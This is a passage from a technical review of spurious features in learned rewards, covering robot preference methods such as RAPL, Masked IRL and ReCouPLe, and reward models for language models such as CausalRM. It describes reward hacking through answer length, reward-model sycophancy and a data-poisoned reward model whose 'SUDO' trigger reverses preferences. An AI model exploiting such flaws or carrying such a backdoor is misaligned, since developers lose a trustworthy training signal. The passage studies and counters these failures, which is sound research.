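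For each task, the person ranked 20 sets of the robot's videos. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings and used it to label 200 more. A standard method, direct preference optimisation, then adjusted the policy to make the preferred movements more likely, without reinforcement learning. The user graded the result in 15 arrangements of each task. The table gives the share of good behaviour:

| | Cup | Fork | Bag |
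|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings by hand, no learned reward | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct prediction, 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct prediction, 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Matching with R3M, no rankings | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Matching with MVP, no rankings | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Averaged over the tasks, RAPL matched the hand-labelled rankings with a fifth of the human effort. With 15 arrangements, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts, so the table doesn't show which of two close methods is better. The gap between RAPL and direct prediction from the same 20 rankings is larger and appears in all three tasks. Saving human effort matters on real robots, where collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

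### Why preferences helped here and not in SIRL's baselines

Preference data produced poor representations in SIRL's experiments and good ones in RAPL's. Pretraining may explain the difference. RAPL added a new layer to a pretrained ResNet-18 and kept the rest of the network fixed. ResNet-18 outputs 512 numbers per image, so the new layer had only about 16,000 weights to learn. In SIRL's arm task, the first layer alone had about two million weights, all starting from random values. When most of the network is fixed, far fewer accidental explanations fit the data.

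Yet direct prediction failed in the realistic simulation, even though it used the same pretrained network and trained the same final layer on the same rankings. The matching reward also failed when it used the original ImageNet encoder. Success required both the adjusted encoder and the comparison with demonstrations. The 10 demonstrations also provided information that direct prediction did not receive, and they tied the reward to behaviour that the user was known to like.

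Tian and colleagues also chose videos whose true rewards were spread roughly evenly from bad to good, whereas SIRL's preference baselines compared randomly chosen trajectories. They used the simulated person's reward to choose the videos, so a designer who lacks the true reward could only approximate that spread.

The most important difference between the two studies is probably what the representation had to support. In SIRL, it had to support 20 new rewards with different weights, and features fitted to one person's preferences unsurprisingly worked badly for others. RAPL's representation only had to support the preference it was trained on. If a user who wanted objects pushed together later wanted them kept apart, RAPL might need new rankings and new demonstrations.

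RAPL does not remove the basic ambiguity. If the objects were red in all the videos the user preferred, the rankings might not show whether the user cared about colour or grouping. The pretrained network and the demonstrations would then determine which property the reward depended on.

### Do pretrained encoders remove spurious features or import them?

A pretrained encoder is trained on many more scenes than any robot's user could provide, so it should depend less on chance patterns in a small data set. But its training task determines which information it keeps. In a review, Bobu and colleagues describe this as replacing hand-written features with hand-written training tasks, and argue that features learned without human input match human concepts mostly by coincidence.

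The failures of RAPL's competitors fit that description. MVP learned to reconstruct pixels, so it had to encode everything visible. Another encoder that Tian and colleagues tested learned from 500 demonstrations to recognise how far a task had progressed. The resulting reward rose whenever an object approached the goal, even if the user didn't want the robot to push one object at a time. On the physical arm, fine-tuning on R3M's reward made the policy worse on the fork and the bag.

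More recent work has mainly studied policies built on large pretrained models, not rewards. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) found that changing the brightness of the images cut the success rate of OpenVLA by 48 per cent and that of $\pi_0$ by 75 per cent. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes a similar dependence on camera position, background and lighting, and reduces it by training the model to predict what happens next while suppressing irrelevant visual factors. A reward can fail differently from a policy, but if it uses a similar encoder, it receives the same incidental information.

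Models that also process language can make errors about the instruction as well as the image, as in the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that a vision-language model can give the same trajectory contradictory rewards when only the phrasing of the task description changes. The meaning of the request is causal and its wording is a distractor, so a reward that changes with the wording depends on a spurious feature that no variation in the robot's movements could expose.

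## Can a stated reason tell the learner which features to use?

Someone who guides a cup around a laptop can usually explain why. A sentence such as "I'm keeping it away from the laptop" shows that the cup's distance from the laptop matters, rather than its position along the table. If the laptop was always on the left, no number of comparisons could distinguish the two. But it is difficult to ensure that the learned reward uses the feature the person named, because a network that receives the words as just another input can still rely on anything that fits the training data.

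Three methods instead use the person's words to constrain training. Pragmatic Feature Preferences creates new comparisons from them, Masked IRL penalises a reward that changes with irrelevant inputs, and ReCouPLe limits which part of a learned representation can explain a preference.

### What silence implies

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) starts from an inference people make in conversation. If someone explains a choice between two mushrooms by their colour and shape, a listener infers that weight didn't matter because the speaker didn't mention it.

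Their method collects more than the overall choice. People also compare the two items feature by feature, for example by saying which mushroom has the better colour, and describe which features decided the matter. The reward is a weighted sum of one learned score per feature, and the loss combines both kinds of comparison:

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{items}} + \beta\,L_{\text{features}}.$$

Both parts are ordinary Bradley-Terry losses, and $\beta = 0.5$ worked best.

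When a person's reason leaves out a feature, the algorithm copies the pair, swaps that feature's values between the two items, and keeps the person's answer. In the laptop example, suppose the preferred path has a clearance $x$ of 1 and a position $z$ of 3, the rejected path has 0 for both, and the person mentions only clearance. After the swap, the preferred path has $x=1$ and $z=0$, and the rejected one has $x=0$ and $z=3$. The original pair had $d_x=1$ and $d_z=3$, and the new one has $d_x=1$ and $d_z=-3$, which previously required someone to move the laptop.

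Together the two pairs change the spurious weight by

$$\Delta w_z = 3\alpha\big[\sigma(w_x - 3w_z) - \sigma(w_x + 3w_z)\big].$$

This is zero when $w_z$ is zero and negative when $w_z$ is positive, so training removes the spurious weight while $w_x$ keeps growing. The algorithm can exchange any combination of unmentioned features, so if a person mentions one of six features, a single answer yields up to 31 additional pairs.

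The method can add a false label when a person doesn't mention a feature that matters to them. Suppose their true reward is $x + 0.5z$, but they mention only clearance because it seemed more important. They prefer the original path by 2.5 points. In the altered pair, that path would lose by 0.5 points, but the algorithm still labels it as preferred. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by exchanging only values that occur in the pair. They assume only that the unmentioned feature was irrelevant to this particular choice.

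In a test on virtual mushrooms with six features, the method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than ordinary preference learning. The advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. This is expected, because the method also learns from the features a person doesn't mention, and more go unmentioned when fewer matter. A second task, about booking flights, used descriptions that people had written for an earlier study. The language model GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features, and the method again did better than ordinary preference learning.

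In a study of 36 people, participants who had to compare every feature took longer than those who gave only overall preferences, and found it harder to describe their preferences. Participants who gave overall preferences and described the important features did not differ significantly from the overall-preference group in time or difficulty, but a moderate difference could easily go undetected with 12 people per group.

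The study doesn't show whether people know their own reasons, because Peng and colleagues gave the participants a reward function, taught them to calculate scores from it, and asked them to answer accordingly. The participants could therefore see which features were relevant. The method also needs a ready-made list of features whose values can change independently. With raw robot states, moving a path along the table would also change its distance from the laptop.

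### A penalty on irrelevant inputs

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to raw states. A robot arm carries a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. A teacher gives demonstrations together with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". One network takes the instruction as an input and learns the rewards for many preferences.

The state has 19 numbers: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the table's height. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of these numbers, and marks each one as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The list of marks is the *mask* $m$. For the laptop instruction, a good mask keeps only the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

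The algorithm then adds random noise to one number at a time and penalises any resulting change in the reward if the mask calls that number irrelevant:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = E\left[\sum_{s\in\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{19}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid \ell) - r(s\mid \ell)\,\big|\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with noise between 0 and 1 added to its $j$-th number. The full loss is the maximum-entropy loss on the demonstrations plus $\lambda L_{\text{mask}}$, with $\lambda = 10$ in simulation and 1 on the physical robot.

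Suppose the instruction is to keep the mug high. In every demonstration, one of the orientation numbers, $q$, happens to rise by three units for each unit of height $h$. The rewards $10h$ and $h + 3q$ then fit the demonstrations equally well. The noise averages 0.5, so the average penalty per state is 0 for the first reward and $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ for the second. This difference pushes training toward the reward based on height alone.

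Each noisy copy acts as a tie with the original state, because the two differ only in an irrelevant number and should receive the same reward. Moya and colleagues had to construct ties between realistic examples, but here a computer can produce them at will, even if no robot could reach the altered state.

However, the mask selects inputs rather than features. The reward for being far to the right depends only on the gripper's position. A correct mask for "Stay away from the laptop" has to keep that position, because the distance to the laptop depends on it, so the penalty wouldn't remove this spurious reward. It also wouldn't have corrected the signed distance in the feeding task, which used the right inputs in the wrong form. Variation in the data has to correct such errors, and Hwang and colleagues' simulated data contained 20 arrangements of the objects.

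The mask also leaves the weights to be learned from the demonstrations. This is sensible because language models are poor at weighing features against each other, according to *ELEMENTAL* (2025), a method that also combines language with demonstrations.

### How much the masks helped

In simulation, the true rewards depended on up to five features, such as distance from the laptop and the mug's orientation. Each feature could count positively, negatively or not at all, which gives 242 possible preferences. The researchers trained on 40 of these, then fine-tuned on 30 new ones. They measured how often the learned reward correctly ranked pairs of unseen trajectories, with the objects in new arrangements.

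The reward network trained with the mask penalty matched or beat the same kind of network trained without it, by up to 15 per cent. It did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference, while the other needed up to 4.7 times as much data for a comparable result. Both networks received the instruction, so the instruction alone did not prevent overfitting.

Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences for the physical arm. The researchers then used each learned reward to pick the best trajectory from a recorded set, for preferences absent from training, and measured the regret. Regret was 59.4 per cent lower with perfect masks, and 44.8 per cent lower with masks from the language model, than with the network without masks.

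Choosing among recorded trajectories is a weaker test than free optimisation, because no recorded path would contain anything like the spinning arm in Reacher. Noise in irrelevant inputs also changed the masked rewards less, but the penalty trains for almost exactly this.

### Vague instructions and wrong masks

People often leave out half of an instruction, such as the object ("Stay away") or whether to approach or avoid it ("Table"). The demonstration can supply the missing half because it shows where the person departed from the obvious route. The researchers took this idea from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025).

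GPT-5 receives the instruction, along with the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points as tables of numbers. If the demonstrated path stays further from the table than the shortest path does, GPT-5 changes "Stay away" to "Stay away from the table". If several readings fit, it returns more than one. GPT-4o then creates the mask from the clarified instruction.

Across five rounds, the clarified instructions included the intended one 76.4 per cent of the time. The effect on the masks was mixed:

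| Instruction | Share of marked inputs that were relevant | Share of relevant inputs that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Clear from the start | 78.9% | 100% |

Clarification removed many irrelevant inputs from the masks. It may also have removed a few relevant ones, though that change is small enough to be chance. Even with clear instructions, about one in five marked inputs was irrelevant.

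Keeping an irrelevant input leaves the learner no worse off than it would be without a mask, but excluding a relevant one can do real harm, and how much depends on how the algorithm applies the mask. The simplest way is to set every excluded input to zero. If the language model wrongly excludes the laptop's position, the network cannot find the laptop, however many demonstrations it gets. This hard masking beat the network without masks when the masks were perfect, but it performed poorly with masks from the language model, and more so as the number of demonstrations grew.

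The penalty tolerates mask errors better. It discourages the network from using a wrongly excluded input, but the network can still learn to use it if the demonstrations support it strongly enough. The same network also learns from many other instructions, most of which have better masks. In the experiments, the penalty remained effective with the language model's masks.

When the instructions were vague, clarifying them and adding the penalty gave a win rate 21.4 per cent higher than that of the network given the vague instructions and no mask. This test was fairly easy because only one feature mattered at a time. The researchers also trained on the clarified instructions from the most accurate of the five rounds, which they could identify only because they knew the right answers.

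MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* describes the arm wiping a table while staying close to it and handing over a bag of crisps while staying away from a person. The team plans to add cameras. That will be a substantial change, because the cube that matters may appear in different pixels from one moment to the next, so no pixel has a fixed meaning that a language model could mark as relevant.

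### Projecting onto the reason

ReCouPLe can work with images because it applies the reason to a learned representation. It comes from the paper with the colour-swapped cubes, by Hwang and colleagues at the University of Southern California. The lead author is not the Hwang who worked on Masked IRL.

T5, a pretrained language model, converts the task description and the person's reason into *embeddings* $\theta$ and $\psi$, lists of numbers that represent their meanings. A trainable network $\phi$ converts the trajectory $\tau$ into a list $\phi(\tau)$ of the same length. The reward is the dot product of this list and the task embedding, $r(\tau) = \phi(\tau)\cdot\theta$. T5 stays fixed, so training can change only $\phi$.

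The method splits $\phi(\tau)$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi - \phi_\parallel.$$

Multiplying each part by $\theta$ splits the reward in the same way, into $r_\parallel$ and $r_\perp$.

Here is the calculation with lists of only two numbers. Let the reason be $\psi = (1,1)$ and the task $\theta = (3,1)$. In trajectory $A$, which the person prefers, the robot picks up a large red cube, and in $B$ a small blue one. Suppose the network currently gives $\phi(A) = (3,-1)$ and $\phi(B) = (1,1)$. For $A$, $\phi\cdot\psi = 2$ and $\lVert\psi\rVert^2 = 2$, so $\phi_\parallel = (1,1)$ and $\phi_\perp = (2,-2)$. The corresponding rewards are $r_\parallel = 3+1 = 4$ and $r_\perp = 6-2 = 4$. The table compares this network with one that explains the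 preference by the stated reason:

| Network | Trajectory | $\phi$ | $r_\parallel$ | $r_\perp$ | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference explained by the remainder | $A$ | (3, −1) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| | $B$ | (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Preference explained by the reason | $A$ | (3, 1) | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| | $B$ | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Both networks prefer $A$ by four points, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats them as equally good. ReCouPLe replaces that loss with terms that distinguish them. One is a Bradley-Terry loss on $r_\parallel$ alone. It is 0.69 for the upper network, which is no better than guessing, and 0.02 for the lower one. Another term penalises the remainder for favouring either trajectory:

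$$L_{\text{eq}} = \big(r_\perp(A) - r_\perp(B)\big)^2.$$

This is 16 for the upper network and zero for the lower one. The remainder can still contribute to the reward, as it does in the lower network, as long as it contributes equally to both trajectories. Another term keeps the part along the reason below a set share of the total, so that the network doesn't put everything into that part.

Requiring equal remainders makes sense when the trajectories differ in only one respect that matters. If they differ in several and the person names just one, the rule penalises real differences in the others. A looser variant requires only that $r_\parallel$ favour the preferred trajectory by more than $r_\perp$ does, and adds the ordinary loss on the total reward.

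### Swapping the colours

Hwang and colleagues tested the method in ManiSkill, a robot simulator. Each scene contained two cubes, and the robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger one. In training, the larger cube was always red in the Pick and Pull tasks and always blue in Push and Place. The test reversed the colours. The stated reason was always that the cube was larger.

In the first set of experiments, the network received each cube's size, colour and position as numbers. The table gives the accuracy after the colour swap when the methods with more than one task trained on Pick and Place:

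| Training | Pick | Place |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Both tasks, no reasons | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Both tasks, reasons as an additional comparison | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, equal remainders | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser variant | 63.3% | 80.7% |

Before the swap, all of them scored at least 94 per cent. The third row adapts the method of Peng and colleagues. It adds a Bradley-Terry loss on $\phi\cdot\psi$, so the preferred trajectory must agree better with the reason than the rejected one does, but it doesn't restrict the remainder. This barely improved the score after the swap.

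The task description, which every multi-task method received, also contained the words "larger cube". As in Masked IRL, giving the network the words as input did not prevent it from using colour.

Removing parts of the method, known as an ablation, leads to the same conclusion. Without the restriction on the remainder, average accuracy after the swap fell from 87.2 to 72.6 per cent. Also removing the limit on the reason's share of the reward left it at 72.7 per cent. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from preventing other features from explaining the preference, and very little from rewarding agreement with the reason.

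With camera images, the plain reward failed much more clearly. These are the results after the swap for the version with all four tasks:

| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Four tasks, reasons as an additional comparison | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
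| ReCouPLe, equal remainders | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

On Pull, the plain reward ranked every pair correctly before the swap and only 5.3 per cent of them afterwards. A score so far below chance means the network had learned to rank almost every pair by colour.

The reasons account for only part of the rise from 5.3 to 98.0 per cent. Training on all four tasks, in two of which the larger cube was blue, already raised accuracy to 58.7 per cent. Adding the reason as another comparison raised it to 83.3 per cent, and restricting the remainder raised it to 98.0 per cent.

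When the network received numbers instead of images, using all four tasks worked almost as well without reasons as with them. ReCouPLe averaged 87.8 per cent after the swap, compared with 86.4 per cent without reasons. On Pull it did slightly worse, with 86.0 per cent against 90.7. The method seems most useful when the spurious feature is easy to learn and the causal one is hard, as with colour and size in an image.

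The researchers also trained policies on the learned rewards, using recorded attempts of varying quality in scenes with swapped colours. Policies trained with ReCouPLe's rewards succeeded more often than those trained with the baselines', most noticeably on Pick and Pull.

### What connects the word to the cube

Nothing obvious makes the direction for "the cube is larger" come to represent size. T5 was trained on text about large cubes, but not on these trajectories, and the network that produces $\phi$ starts with no link to T5's directions. If the larger cube were red in every training example, the network could encode redness along $\psi$ and still satisfy all the losses.

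The connection comes from using the same reason in several tasks. Substituting the projection into the reward gives

$$r_\parallel = \frac{(\phi\cdot\psi)(\psi\cdot\theta)}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}.$$

For a given task, $\psi\cdot\theta$ is a fixed number, so the trajectory affects $r_\parallel$ only through $\phi\cdot\psi$. All the task descriptions mention the larger cube, so $\psi\cdot\theta$ probably has the same sign for each. If so, $\phi\cdot\psi$ must be higher for the red cube in Pick and for the blue cube in Place. Size can meet both requirements, but redness can't. Without reasons, a network can reward red along the direction of one task description and blue along the direction of another.

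Every colour-swap test of ReCouPLe used training data from at least two tasks with opposite colours. The tests therefore show that a shared reason helps a network combine evidence from different tasks, but not that a sentence can break a correlation that holds throughout the data. Pragmatic Feature Preferences and Masked IRL avoid this gap because a person or a language model links the words to particular inputs, though this requires named inputs.

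Another experiment, in Meta-World, used the same design with background colour as the distractor. Good attempts at pushing a puck had a blue background and poor ones a grey background, and the colours were reversed for pushing a puck around a wall. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, networks trained on one task without reasons ranked 23.3 per cent of pairs correctly for the plain push and 11.3 per cent for the push around a wall. The looser variant of ReCouPLe reached 79.3 and 90.0 per cent, and the strict variant reached 71.3 and 76.0 per cent. The looser variant did better here because these attempts differed in many ways and the reasons varied from pair to pair.

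Shared reasons can also help with a new task. The researchers trained on three Meta-World tasks (pushing a puck, pushing it around a wall, and lifting it over a wall) and tested on a fourth, lifting it without a wall. Accuracy was 54.7 per cent without reasons and 66.3 per cent with the strict version of ReCouPLe. In Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues' earlier workshop paper, *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*, the new task was pushing without a wall, and accuracy rose from 32.8 to 78.9 per cent with the looser variant. How well a reward transfers evidently depends a great deal on which tasks it was trained on.

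### Reasons that people might really give

Writing a reason for every comparison would be tiresome, but Hwang and colleagues found that ReCouPLe kept most of its accuracy with fewer reasons. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, it ranked 78.3 per cent of the colour-swapped Pick pairs correctly, compared with 82.0 per cent when every pair had one. Reasons also reduced the number of comparisons needed. With 200 comparisons per task, ReCouPLe reached 73.3 per cent on Pick, more than the 69.3 per cent that the same network reached without reasons on 2,000.

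The exact wording mattered little. The researchers replaced the standard sentence with 16 alternatives, including "cube is bigger", "red cube is larger" and "smaller cube is not picked". Accuracy on Pick rose slightly, to 86.7 per cent, even though some of the sentences mentioned the misleading colour.

A program wrote all of these reasons, and it knew the true reward. In the cube tests, the reason was always correct and was the only thing that mattered. The Meta-World reasons were more realistic. There the true reward is a sum of components, such as grip and progress towards the goal. The program calculated the preferred attempt's advantage $\Delta_j$ on each component and chose one to mention with probability

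$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(\Delta_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\Delta_k)}.$$

If the advantages are 2, 0 and −1, the program mentions the first component 84 per cent of the time. It mentions the last one 4 per cent of the time, although the preferred attempt was worse on that component. The method therefore tolerated some incomplete reasons and perhaps a few wrong ones. But these errors were random, and a person who always blames the laptop when the speed of the arm is what bothers them would mislead the learner in the same direction every time.

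An incorrect reason can mislead any method that trusts it, and can do the most harm to the methods that enforce it most strictly. If someone chooses a cube because it is red but says they chose it for its size, ReCouPLe with equal remainders will prevent colour from explaining the choice. Without the stated reason, the network might have correctly learned that colour mattered.

People also have to put the reason into words, which SIRL's similarity questions do not require. A person may find a robot's approach unsettling but be unable to say whether its speed, angle or closeness is the cause. None of these experiments tested such a case. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive to collect, and that they tested ReCouPLe only in simulation.

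A robot could take over part of this work by asking about the features it is unsure of, so that the person doesn't have to think of them unprompted. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have a robot estimate which features the demonstrations cover too thinly, describe those features in ordinary language, and request demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in a user study with a physical arm, the robot recovered the intended reward significantly better with these requests than with random requests or passive data collection.

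## Do reward models for language models fail in the same way?

A reward model for a language model scores an answer to a prompt, and developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The prompt and answer together correspond to the robot's state. A pretrained language model converts them into a list of numbers, $h$, typically a few thousand long, and a linear layer turns $h$ into a reward. Training on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss usually changes both the pretrained model and the linear layer, so the features and the reward are again learned together.

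A spurious feature can arise here as it did in the laptop example. If people preferred thorough answers, and those answers were also longer, a reward for length would fit their choices. A language model can then lengthen an answer without making it more thorough, much as the robot arm could spin faster without reaching the target.

Reward models for language models, however, start from a pretrained representation. It already contains information about meaning, which should make causal features easier to find, but it also contains information about length and style. The data are also more varied than in the robot experiments. Preference sets for text can contain tens of thousands of comparisons on many different prompts, though even these don't remove a correlation that is present throughout the data. Finally, text has no compact list of state variables, so an engineer can't remove an answer's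 length or tone by deleting a single input, as they could with a joint's speed in a robot's state.

### Length bias in both directions

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. They paired a correct answer with an incorrect one of similar length, then expanded the correct answer from about 170 words to about 480. An unbiased reward model would pick the correct answer equally often at either length. An older model did no better than chance on the original pairs but usually picked the correct answer once it was long, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, which appears to have overcorrected.

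To reduce the bias, Fein and colleagues subtracted the average representation of the short correct answers from that of the long ones. This gives a direction $p$, scaled to length one, that roughly stands for verbosity. They then removed the part of every representation that points along it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p\cdot h)\,p.$$

ReCouPLe uses the same projection with a stated reason, but this method discards the projected part. It narrowed the gap between short and long answers, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

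The method did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. On questions that the reward models could otherwise answer, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63 per cent of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also made them less likely to favour correct suggestions. Agreement is often a sign of a correct answer, and the representation does not separate agreement from correctness.

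### Causal and non-causal factors in CausalRM

Removing a direction requires someone to name the bias first. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this with a method called CausalRM. In their causal graph, which resembles the one for robot preferences, the prompt $x$ and answer $y$ contain causal factors $z^c$ and non-causal factors $z^{nc}$, such as length. An ordinary reward model lets both affect the learned reward. Yang and colleagues require *causal invariance*, meaning that the reward is independent of the non-causal factors:

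$$r(x,y) \perp z^{nc}.$$

If only the length of a solution changes, for example, its reward should stay the same.

CausalRM adds an encoder that turns $h$ into two shorter lists, 128 numbers for $z^c$ and 512 for $z^{nc}$. For each number the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and during training it draws a random value from that normal distribution. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $z^c$ alone. The encoder and the language model beneath it are trained to minimise

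$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + 0.001\,(L^c_{KL} + L^{nc}_{KL} + L_{\text{rec}}) - 0.05\,L_{\text{adv}}.$$

The first term, $L_{\text{pref}}$, is the Bradley-Terry loss on the reward. The two KL terms charge for information. Each number in $z^c$ and $z^{nc}$ costs

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

This is zero if $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every answer, in which case the number is pure noise. For a number with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this term is about 2.3. Training therefore pushes the encoder to drop information that does not reduce the rest of the loss.

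The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the squared error when another layer rebuilds $h$ from both lists. It discourages the encoder from discarding too much of the information in $h$.

The last term, $L_{\text{adv}}$, is the Bradley-Terry loss of a second linear layer, $a$, which learns to predict the preference from $z^{nc}$. The term is adversarial because $a$ is trained to lower this loss and the encoder to raise it. The gradient's sign is reversed between $a$ and the encoder during backpropagation, so the encoder learns to remove whatever in $z^{nc}$ helps predict the preference.

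Nothing in these losses identifies length as non-causal. In the laptop data, position along the table predicts the preference as well as clearance does, so the adversarial term would push both out of $z^{nc}$. It would not keep position out of $z^c$, the only list that affects the reward. The KL penalty on $z^c$ favours a compact summary, but $x+3z$ is as compact as $x$. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal factors can be recovered, up to an invertible transformation, but only if the data vary suitably. That variation has to supply the information missing from the preferences.

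### What CausalRM achieved

Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM on maths, with pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and on dialogue, with judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness collected by the AI company Anthropic. The reward models started from language models with 7 billion parameters. The researchers compared CausalRM with a standard reward model and two others. GoalRM trains the representation to distinguish preferred from rejected answers with an additional contrastive loss, and InfoRM compresses it into a single list with a KL penalty. They then trained language models on the maths rewards with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs:

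| | Standard | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy, maths | 67.9 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 70.1 |
| Reward accuracy, maths from other collections | 83.0 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Reward accuracy, dialogue | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
| Reward accuracy, dialogue from other collections | 59.7 | 60.7 | 59.8 | 62.3 |
| Maths problems solved by the trained policy | 67.8 | 72.5 | 48.0 | 74.0 |
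| Problems solved, other collections | 83.1 | 88.5 | 49.9 | 89.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, the language model solved 66.9 per cent of the problems in the fifth row. Training on InfoRM's reward made it much worse, although InfoRM's accuracy was within two points of the standard model's. The policy often wrote truncated solutions without the final answer in the required format. As in the robot experiments, accuracy on held-out pairs did little to predict this failure. CausalRM's policy was the best, but only 1.5 points ahead of GoalRM's.

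For dialogue, another language model compared the policies' answers. On prompts from the same source as the training data, it rated the answers of CausalRM's policy better than those of the standard model's policy in 54.8 per cent of cases and worse in 12.1 per cent. Two other judge models also favoured CausalRM, though language models may share a bias towards certain styles.

CausalRM's reward also depended less on length. Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred maths solutions by length and compared the average normalised reward across groups. The standard deviation between groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods designed to counter length bias. When they edited a solution's final answer, CausalRM's reward changed more than the others', so it had not become insensitive to all changes.

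In a further test, the researchers added a spurious feature to the dialogue data by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. If they chose the answers independently, the phrase appeared only on the preferred answer in 64 per cent of pairs and only on the rejected one in 4 per cent. At those odds of 16 to 1, the reward that best fits the data adds $\ln 16$, or about 2.8 points, for the phrase. A method that ignores the phrase therefore fits the data less well.

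In the test, the phrase was equally common in both kinds of answer. Compared with training on unaltered data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard model, 4.0 for InfoRM and 1.7 for CausalRM. This test is milder than the colour swap for robots because it removed the correlation rather than reversing it.

Compression seems to explain much of this robustness. Removing both KL penalties from CausalRM reduced its accuracy on this test from 70.6 to 46.0 per cent, while removing the adversarial layer reduced it to 67.3 per cent. On maths, removing that layer raised the variation with length from 0.03 to 0.13. Yang and colleagues say the layer stops information about the reward from leaking into $z^{nc}$, but this alone doesn't explain the benefit, because the reward never uses $z^{nc}$. The layer may help because its reversed gradient also changes the language model that supplies both lists.

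### Finding unstable features inside a finished model

CausalRM has to train the reward model from the start. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead looks for brittle features in a finished one. The study began with pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and altered them in three ways that were meant to preserve their meaning:

- **Paraphrase.** The gradient of the reward identified the five most influential places in each answer, and GPT-4o reworded the text there. This continued for up to 15 rounds or until the ranking flipped.
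- **Added phrases.** The better answer received a closing warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and the worse one a closing endorsement.
- **Trigger word.** The word "SUDO" was added to the prompt. This applied only to a model whose training data had been poisoned so that the word would reverse its preferences.

On Anthropic's harmlessness data, paraphrases flipped 41 per cent of the rankings that a leading 8-billion-parameter reward model had got right, and added phrases flipped 36 per cent. In the poisoned model, the trigger word flipped 92.5 per cent.

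To find the features responsible, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*. This network converts the activity of one layer into a much longer list, here 16,384 features, and is trained to rebuild the original activity with only a few of them active at a time. Each feature is then more likely to correspond to a single recognisable concept. They ranked the features by how much more active they were in altered answers than in the originals:

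$$\text{score}(j) = E[z_j(\text{altered})] - E[z_j(\text{original})].$$

Their first remedy, *feature steering*, almost switches off the 200 features with the highest scores. Their second, *residual correction*, leaves the network unchanged and adds a learned weighted sum of all the features to its reward. The weights are trained to restore the right order in altered pairs while changing the reward of unaltered answers as little as possible.

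The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers selected only pairs that this model had ranked correctly in their original form and wrongly when altered. The model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 87.0 per cent.

| Alteration and remedy | Original pairs still correct | Altered pairs corrected | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, steering | 85.8% | 29.5% | 81.4% |
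| Paraphrase, residual correction | 93.8% | 20.5% | 87.1% |
| Added phrases, steering | 83.9% | 25.2% | 81.3% |
| Added phrases, residual correction | 96.1% | 81.3% | 86.4% |

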